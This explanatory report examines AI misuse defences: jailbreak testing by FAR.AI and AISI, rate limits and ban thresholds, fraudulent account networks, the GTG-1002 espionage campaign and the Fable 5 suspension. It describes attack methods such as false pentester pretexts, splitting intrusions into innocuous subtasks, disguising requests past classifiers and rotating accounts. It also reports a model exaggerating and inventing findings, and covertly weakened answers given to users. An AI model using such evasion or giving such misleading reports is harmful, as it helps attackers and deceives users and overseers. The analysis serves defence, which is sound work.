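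The two results are compatible. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker has none of this information but can adapt to refusals, which FAR.AI's software could not do. The two groups' results also differed for the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak in it, while AISI's experts found one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

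OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason as Anthropic does, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, too many to find a separate jailbreak for each. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model completed 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark before OpenAI strengthened the defences, and none afterwards. Even at a dollar per GPU hour, the search would have cost about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound.

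A cheaper method can also make a lower bound obsolete. AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 to run once it had been developed. Timm and colleagues excluded such adaptive attacks because running them against so many requests would have been too expensive.

Expert time may be a better measure for well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although his team eventually broke every system it tested. Gleave estimates that a determined outside expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. AISI's much shorter times on GPT-5.6 Sol show how much inside information helps.

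Letting an attacker adapt can also change which model looks safest. The networking company Cisco compared single messages with adaptive conversations on 15 slightly older models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Adaptive conversations raised the attack success rate from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4, and from 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest rate in conversations, at about 8%. FAR.AI's ranking could change in the same way once it adds adaptive attacks, although it tested none of the models that Cisco did.

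### Moving to the weakest model

FAR.AI plausibly argues that attackers will try different models to find the weakest, but the test measured models rather than attackers' behaviour, so it cannot show how often this happens.

The researchers' own work is a small example of persistence. Commercial models often refused to help rate the harmful test requests, so the researchers used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They had also used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the requests. Some evidence suggests that real attackers are persistent too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

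Moving to another model helps an attacker only if that model can do the job. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies this idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Like Anthropic's scale, it puts capability gain first, and it includes less guarded models among the existing alternatives. By this logic, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break does a lot for public safety on tasks that only Fable 5 can do, but little on tasks that Grok, which costs about $100 to break, can do equally well.

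FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so an attacker with its toolkit would gain nothing by switching among them. The attacker could use an open-weight model instead. FAR.AI left these models out of the first leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them, but Gleave says its testers have never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects that if every American developer adopted the best existing safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. How much harm the safeguards would prevent depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the guarded ones.

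## Rate limits and bans against attackers with many accounts

The prices FAR.AI calculated for breaking each model cover only the attacker's requests. He also needs an account, and rate limits and bans are much less effective if he can easily get another.

### How a token bucket works

Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers, describes a common method called a token bucket. Each customer has an imaginary bucket that holds up to B permits. The server adds permits at a steady rate of r per second until the bucket is full, and every request uses one up. If the bucket is empty, the server rejects the request and usually tells the customer how many seconds to wait. In any period of t seconds, a customer can therefore make at most

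B + r × t

requests. Programmers call the permits tokens, but they have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads and writes.

Suppose the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one per second. A customer can send 60 requests at once and then one every second, or 86,460 in the first day. A simple counter that allowed 60 requests a minute and reset on the minute would let through 120 within two seconds if half arrived just before the reset and half just after. The bucket would let through about 62 in the same time.

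Honest businesses need high rate limits. An organisation in Anthropic's lowest standard tier can send Claude Opus 5 up to 1,000 requests a minute. At that rate, the 10,000 attempts that Hughes and colleagues allowed for each forbidden request would take ten minutes, and the 60,000 requests that FAR.AI sent each model in its first stage would take an hour. New organisations may start with lower limits, which rise as they build a history of use. Anthropic describes these starting limits as part of its defence against fraud.

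A rate limit caps the number of attempts an account can make per day, but not the total. With a limit of 100 attempts a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts can make them in ten days from one account, or in one day from ten accounts. A monthly spending cap comes closer to limiting the total. Anthropic's cap is $500 in its lowest standard tier, which would pay for 50,000 attempts a month at one cent each, and $200,000 in its highest.

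### Whose requests share a bucket

If each access key had its own rate limit, a customer could get more attempts by creating more keys. Anthropic instead counts all of an organisation's requests together, and OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits for each organisation and for each project within it. Anthropic also applies one combined limit to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so switching between them doesn't give a customer more attempts.

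An attacker can still register a second organisation. The provider may notice that both use the same payment card or network address, but the attacker can avoid these links. Virtual cards give one person many card numbers. Residential proxies send traffic through ordinary home connections, so each account seems to belong to a different household.

Counting by organisation works less well when the customer has users of its own. The school with the homework assistant has one account with the provider, so all its pupils share one allowance. A pupil who sends thousands of messages could use it up, and banning the account for her jailbreaks could cut off the whole school. The school should set its own limit for each pupil, because the provider can't tell which pupil sent which message unless the school passes that information on.

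### From flags to a ban

Account monitoring starts with flags, records that a classifier or a person found an exchange suspicious. One flag is weak evidence because classifiers make mistakes, so a provider can add up an account's flags over days or weeks and act when the total passes a threshold. Reviewers may then read some of the exchanges, or software may impose a penalty immediately.

Some penalties are milder than a ban. While testing a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found that the feature could help people generate and distribute spam. Before launch, the company added an option to switch it off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

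Monitoring can also react to patterns across messages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the example of a user who makes many queries within an hour about ever more specific techniques for exploiting software flaws. An input filter might pass each query, but the sequence suggests that the user is collecting what he needs for an attack.

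### The chance of success before the k-th flag

Suppose that a provider bans an account at its k-th flag. Each attempt has one of three results: an unflagged success with probability p, a flag with probability f, or a failure without a flag, with probability 1 − p − f. Unflagged failures cost the attacker only time. The probability that a flag arrives before a success is therefore

f + (1 − p − f)f + (1 − p − f)²f + … = f / (p + f).

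After each flag the same contest begins again. The attacker loses the account with nothing to show for it only if the flag wins k times running, so his chance of at least one success before the ban is

1 − (f / (p + f))^k.

With p = 0.001, f = 0.5 and k = 5, this is about 1%, so he needs about 100 accounts on average. With 100 accounts, he has a 63% chance of at least one success, and he needs about 300 for a 95% chance.

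With the ban, the attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average. But half of his attempts raise a flag, so each account lasts for only about ten attempts before he has to replace it. How well the ban deters him therefore depends on the price of an account. Replacements add about $200 to the cost of one success if an account costs $2, and about $5,000 if it costs $50.

An attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit might need a search of about 2,700 harmful requests on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At ten requests per account, that would use up 270 accounts.

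### Delays, disguises and expiring flags

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p and f stay the same. An attacker who learns from each refusal can raise p, and he can lower f by wording his requests more innocently. If only 5% of attempts raise a flag instead of 50%, and p is still 0.001, each account has a 9% chance of success and he needs about 11 accounts. Once he has a prompt that works reliably, he can use it from a new account without repeating the search.

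It also counts only unflagged successes. If the provider's software flags a reply after the attacker has received it, he keeps the text even if he loses the account. That may be enough if he wanted a single answer, but losing the account is more disruptive to a project that requires hundreds.

The calculation also assumes that the ban takes effect immediately. If a review takes 24 hours and the account can make 100 attempts an hour in the meantime, those 2,400 extra attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one success, compared with the 1% chance before the fifth flag. A limit of ten attempts an hour reduces the 91% to 21%. Rate limits are therefore more useful combined with bans than alone, because they restrict what an attacker can do before a ban takes effect.

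Flags also have to expire, or every busy honest user would eventually collect enough for a ban. If they expire after a month, a patient attacker can stop at four flags and wait. At f = 0.5, the attacker gets about eight attempts a month from each account, so 1,000 attempts would take about ten years with one account but about five weeks with 100.

The UK AISI ran its automated search against strong classifiers from accounts exempt from bans. It notes that the repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts banned, which supports its case for monitoring across requests.

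### Networks of fraudulent accounts

The best public evidence on how many accounts an organised group can obtain comes from companies that were copying Claude rather than jailbreaking it. They used distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from doing it with Claude without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China.

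Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, far more than the ten or so attempts an account with a 50% flag rate would survive.

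Much of this access came through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

The requests looked ordinary. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and followed the same timing. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

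These accounts lasted because they were rarely used to request anything dangerous, so a jailbreaker could not expect as many exchanges from each. The size of the network is still worrying, because with f = 0.5 and k = 5, an attacker with 20,000 accounts would get about 200,000 attempts. That would be enough for one success on average even if p were only five in a million.

An attacker with many accounts can continue after a bulk ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or over 800 per account. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which had used disposable e-mail addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

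Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network to the organisation behind it before acting, instead of banning its accounts one at a time. The ban formula shows why this could help. Suppose the provider can link accounts in groups of 50, adds up the flags for each group and bans all 50 accounts at the fifth flag. Each group then gets only as many attempts as a single account did before, so an attacker who needed 100 accounts on average now needs 100 groups, or 5,000 accounts. However, the provider must leave a suspicious account open while it looks for the others, and a mistaken link could get a group of honest customers banned.

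Another of the campaigns shows that attackers look for weaker safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees gave up when the safeguards reduced the quality of what they could collect, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

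These counts and attributions all come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses and used the February disclosure to argue for restricting advanced chip exports to China. That is a reason to be cautious about its wider conclusions, such as how much Claude contributed to the Chinese models. The finding that organised buyers can get thousands of accounts and replace them after a ban rests on simpler evidence from the company's own account records.

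### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The second case did involve a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Its roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

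The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also built software around Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets Claude write and run programs with little supervision. This software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. A professional tester might ask for any one of these jobs. The software kept track of the overall plan, so each instance lacked the context that would have revealed the purpose.

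People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the victim's system, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Banning accounts after a set number of flags does little to stop this method. An account completes kp/f jobs on average before its k-th flag, so if half of the jobs succeed without a flag and only one in a hundred raises one, it would complete about 250 jobs before its fifth flag. Rate limits would not have helped much either. At its busiest, the group's system carried out several operations a second, which would fit within the 1,000 requests a minute that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows today.

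Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It says it caught the attack because the activity was sustained, which fits the idea that monitoring can catch a long operation whose separate steps look innocent. Investigators then spent ten days working out the operation's full extent. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

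By then the group had succeeded in a handful of intrusions. Claude had collected passwords and other credentials, moved through victims' internal systems and extracted private data. In one database theft, Claude's part of the work took two to six hours. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to other teams, so closing the Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders from those networks.

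Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown. It is also unclear how many of the roughly 30 targets escaped because of the bans. Some attacks failed instead because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, and the operators had to check its claims. The safest conclusion is that monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts but did not prevent its first successes.

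Attackers have since adopted the same approach more widely. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding similar automated operations among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One criminal group stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key is especially useful because it comes with the owner's good record and established rate limits. A ban that stops the thief also cuts off the owner.

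Splitting up a task also conceals fraud. A Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and didn't reveal that the user was paying to talk to someone he believed was real. A provider could detect the deception only by looking beyond individual conversations.

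### Honest users among the flagged

Monitoring that looks for weaker and more scattered signs will also flag more honest users. Suppose 100 of a service's million accounts belong to attackers. If monitoring wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest accounts, it flags about 1,000 of them. Even if it catches all 100 attacker accounts, about 10 of every 11 flagged accounts are honest. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01% before attackers made up half of the flagged accounts.

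A provider could have people review every case before a ban. At 20 minutes each, 1,100 reviews would take about 370 hours. The Frontier Model Forum warns that manual review is slow and hard to expand, and that abuse is hard to define accurately without also flagging harmless research.

Requiring more flags before a ban protects honest users but gives attackers more attempts. The following table keeps the attacker's p at 0.001 and f at 0.5. It assumes that each honest account makes 1,000 requests before its flags expire. It also assumes that each of those requests has a 0.05% chance of raising a flag, the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 classifiers refused production traffic.

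| Flags before a ban | Accounts the attacker needs on average | Honest accounts banned per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | about 393,000 |
| 2 | 251 | about 90,000 |
| 3 | 167 | about 14,000 |
| 5 | 101 | about 170 |
| 10 | 51 | fewer than 1 |

The third column falls much faster than the second, but this does not make a threshold of five or ten an easy choice, because real mistakes are not spread randomly across users. A classifier that guards against biological weapons will hardly ever flag a novelist and may often flag someone who studies viruses. If 5% of a vaccine researcher's requests raise a flag, she reaches her fifth flag after about 100 requests. The average across all users does not show this, and a higher threshold would only delay her ban.

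### Identity checks

A provider can ask a customer it suspects to prove their identity before it decides whether to ban them. Anthropic does this when it detects signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. A mistaken check usually harms an honest user much less than a mistaken ban, although it could still exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous.

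An identity check makes each replacement account more expensive for an attacker, because a convincing false identity or a willing accomplice costs more than an e-mail address, which is almost free. Checking everyone at registration would affect all of an attacker's accounts but also every honest user. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users but may miss accounts that behave normally until the attacker needs them.

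Attackers concentrate on the sign-up routes with the weakest checks. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for education, security research and start-ups, which are groups a provider would normally want to admit easily. It tightened verification for all three.

Even a thorough identity check cannot show who uses an account afterwards. One account that Anthropic investigated in 2026 belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Reselling also makes an account's flag count harder to interpret, because one customer's requests can get the account banned while another's go unnoticed among the rest.

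Bans can fail even after a careful investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay networks. The platform's operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. He also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models.

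### Privacy and missing records

A provider needs some record of an account's requests to connect them over several weeks. Many businesses do not want such a record to exist, because their requests may contain patients' details or trade secrets. Some therefore use Claude through services with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the text of requests and replies.

A classifier can still block a request under such an arrangement, since it needs the text only for a moment. But investigators can't reread old conversations to see how they are related. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its scientists continued to access Claude this way after the bans. A provider could keep a count of flags without the text, but reviewers couldn't check whether the flags were justified.

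Keeping data for longer reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In one investigation, Anthropic found that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics maker, had been sending its users' conversations to Claude to produce training data. The conversations contained the names, contact details and company data of hundreds of people, who would have had little reason to think that Anthropic could read those conversations. Anthropic also studies how people use Claude with a less intrusive tool that groups conversations by broad topic, but an investigator deciding whether to ban a particular person needs more detail.

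### Trusted-access programmes

Some providers deal with this conflict by offering sensitive capabilities only to people they have vetted. In a trusted-access programme, a hospital's security team might get help with attack techniques that the public model refuses to discuss. The provider can then set stricter thresholds for everyone else, because the professionals with the best reasons to ask can get help through the programme.

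Anthropic argues that such programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. In one case it describes, a researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and then to build a system for designing new toxins. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the same system could have designed paralysing agents. The biology classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked the medical research along with any misuse.

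The case is good evidence that the text of a request may not reveal the user's intent, but weaker evidence that vetting the user would reveal it. The researcher's work belonged to a state-supported programme, so a check of his credentials might well have confirmed that he was a real scientist. The provider would still have to make a political judgement about which institutions and governments to trust, which it can't settle with a classifier or an identity document.

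The Frontier Model Forum lists more practical difficulties. Applicants can fabricate credentials, people change jobs after a provider has approved them, and legitimate organisations can employ people who misuse their access. Vetting large numbers of people by hand is also hard. Smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict requirements, so a large bank could get help that a small charity with the same security problem could not. A vetted account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so providers also need to keep monitoring approved users.

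## Claude Fable 5: launch, withdrawal and return

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure, through the Project Glasswing programme. Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was open to everyone. Three days later, the US government restricted access to both versions after learning of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all customers. There was no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

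### The safeguards at launch

Anthropic expected people to jailbreak Fable 5 and tried to ensure that successful jailbreaks would be narrow or take substantial resources, and that it would detect them quickly. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, added classifiers, reserved Mythos 5 for vetted users and searched stored conversations for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a rule some of them disliked.

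The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimated that the classifiers would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 2026 Constitutional Classifiers had flagged 0.05% of requests. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered more subjects, but Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

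Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the launch produced no universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK's AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*.

### What the cybersecurity classifiers block

Defenders do many of the same things as attackers, so cybersecurity requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones. In July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish:

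| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
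| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic's rule on finding software flaws depends on what other models can do. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that the software's owner can fix it. If only Fable 5 or a top expert could find it, Anthropic wants the classifiers to intervene. But a classifier often has to judge the request before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. This may be one reason Anthropic also blocked so many low-risk requests.

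### The safety margin

Classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between what they allow and what they block. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which keeps dangerous requests well away from that boundary.

To see how the margin works, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and dangerous ones score 70 or more. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers a request's score by ten points. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 upwards, a dangerous request that would have scored 75 now scores 65 and gets through. If it blocks everything from 40 upwards, that request is still blocked, and the attacker would need a disguise worth more than 35 points to get it through. The ten-point disguise lets through only requests that would have scored between 40 and 50, which are probably harmless.

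A wide margin therefore makes many jailbreaks minor, because the answer they get is one the classifier should arguably have allowed. Anthropic classed the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from universal ones and from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour.

The margin gives much less protection if a disguise changes the score a lot. An attacker who can make a dangerous request look like a routine homework question might lower its score from 75 to 10, which is below the boundary whether it is set at 70 or 40. The margin also blocks honest users. In the invented example, they lose access for any work that scores between 40 and 70, much of which would be ordinary computer security.

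### Why a weaker model answers

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the system notified the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. For an honest user, a weaker answer is usually better than a refusal, so the fallback makes false alarms less harmful and a wide safety margin easier to tolerate.

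It also gives an attacker very little. Let V_F be the value to him of Fable 5's answer to a dangerous request, and V_W the value of the weaker model's answer. If the classifiers catch a share q of his attempts, the average value of an attempt is

(1 − q) × V_F + q × V_W.

He could have had V_W by asking the weaker model in the first place. What he gains from the existence of Fable 5 is therefore

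(1 − q) × (V_F − V_W).

The provider can reduce this gain by catching more attempts, and there is no gain for tasks the weaker model does equally well. Falling back to the weaker model protects the public at least as well as a refusal would, if that model is already on sale and keeps its own safeguards.

The best fallback model may differ between subjects. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, which it judged less capable in biology than Fable 5. In November, it was still sending blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The fallback also doesn't always complete an honest user's task. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Fable 5 and its successor scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

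Anthropic at first hid the restriction on one subject, the development of advanced AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests on this subject, with no notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to attack, but it also leaves honest users relying on answers that the company has made worse. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

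### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, they essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, after the government learned of the report. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

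The order, which was aimed at foreigners, took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including American customers such as the network defenders who had been using Mythos 5. Its other models stayed available. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

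### The dispute over its seriousness

The account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which opposed the order. The letter cited national security powers but gave no details of the concern. Officials presented their evidence orally, and Anthropic inferred that the evidence was about the Amazon report.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could also identify the flaws described in the report, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In the formula, V_F and V_W were therefore equal for these tasks, so an attacker would have gained nothing however often the classifiers failed.

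If Anthropic's tests are right, they are a good argument that the output did no harm, but a weaker defence of the safeguards, because a jailbreak with trivial results can still be evidence that q is lower than the developer thought. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report, so it can't show what the same technique would have produced on code with a flaw that only Fable 5 could find.

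Anthropic calls the reported behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That description fits the search for flaws, which other models could do, but it fits the exploit code less well, because Anthropic classed exploit development as high-risk in its July list. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had said only that the model identified a few minor flaws that were already known.

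The company also objected to how the government had acted. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts. It warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models. That is probably true, because testers find narrow jailbreaks in every company's models. But the government may have intended a narrower rule that covered only models with unusual abilities to attack computer systems. Three days after the launch, officials could hardly have known how far the jailbreak extended, and a short suspension gave them time to find out.

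The outside evidence is mixed but mostly favours Anthropic's view of its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a July test that found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but the test used the version that Anthropic had strengthened after the order. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this judgement but relies on Anthropic's account.

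In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer, even though developers can usually fix jailbreaks they know about. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks and announced a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

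### The new classifier

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the new safeguards block that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the rest may yield some information but not enough to help an attacker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* gives the same figure, citing Anthropic.

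With a 99% block rate, the retry formula gives an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter. Account monitoring could reduce that to about 5% per account if every block counted as a flag and the provider banned accounts at the fifth flag. The 99% block rate applies only to the reported technique, and a reworded version might get through more often.

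Anthropic could not safely ban people after five blocks, because the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Users had already complained about the filters at launch, so the new classifier made an existing problem worse to block something Anthropic itself described as nearly harmless. That may still have been a sensible tradeoff to get the model back on sale.

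### Later changes to the safeguards

Anthropic spent the following months reducing these false alarms. At launch, it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because it judged that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model, Opus 5, about 85% less often. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5. The 85% figure doesn't show how well the new classifier catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally does so, but it published no miss rate with the announcement.

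The cybersecurity rules changed in September with a new version of the model. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users may now search for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits for them. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this drop came from allowing requests that the old rules blocked, so it does not mean that the classifiers became 60% more accurate.

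Less than three months after the order, Anthropic was letting everyone do the kind of work that made up most of the Amazon report. This suggests that searching for flaws had been in the safety margin from the start, as Anthropic claimed. It does not prove that the order was a mistake, because rival models had also improved in the meantime and exploit writing remained blocked.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version on 9 November. In early testing, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Two successive reductions of 60% would leave cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their earlier level, although Anthropic measured the two across different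 sets of products. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders would need to attack them to confirm this.

Anthropic also relaxed the 30-day data rule. From September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic keeping their data. This exemption was to last until Anthropic finished a system that stores the records on cloud servers the customer controls. By default, the customer's staff will then do any human review. This should work well when an employee misuses a company's account, but less well when the company is the attacker.

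Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the safeguards on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, it had tested the safeguards itself, hired two outside organisations and used automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. "Critical" is the top level of the severity scale Anthropic proposed in July, so the statement does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, and the company had said in June that it expected some.

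### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute in June showed that the government and Anthropic had no common scale for rating jailbreaks. Security teams have long used a scoring system called CVSS to rank ordinary software flaws, and Anthropic's June announcement proposed creating a similar one for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis for security practitioners, describes the proposal as an important part of the announcement that was easy to miss amid the news of the suspension.

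Anthropic published a draft in July, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. Output that mixes good answers with many wrong ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
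- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores zero.

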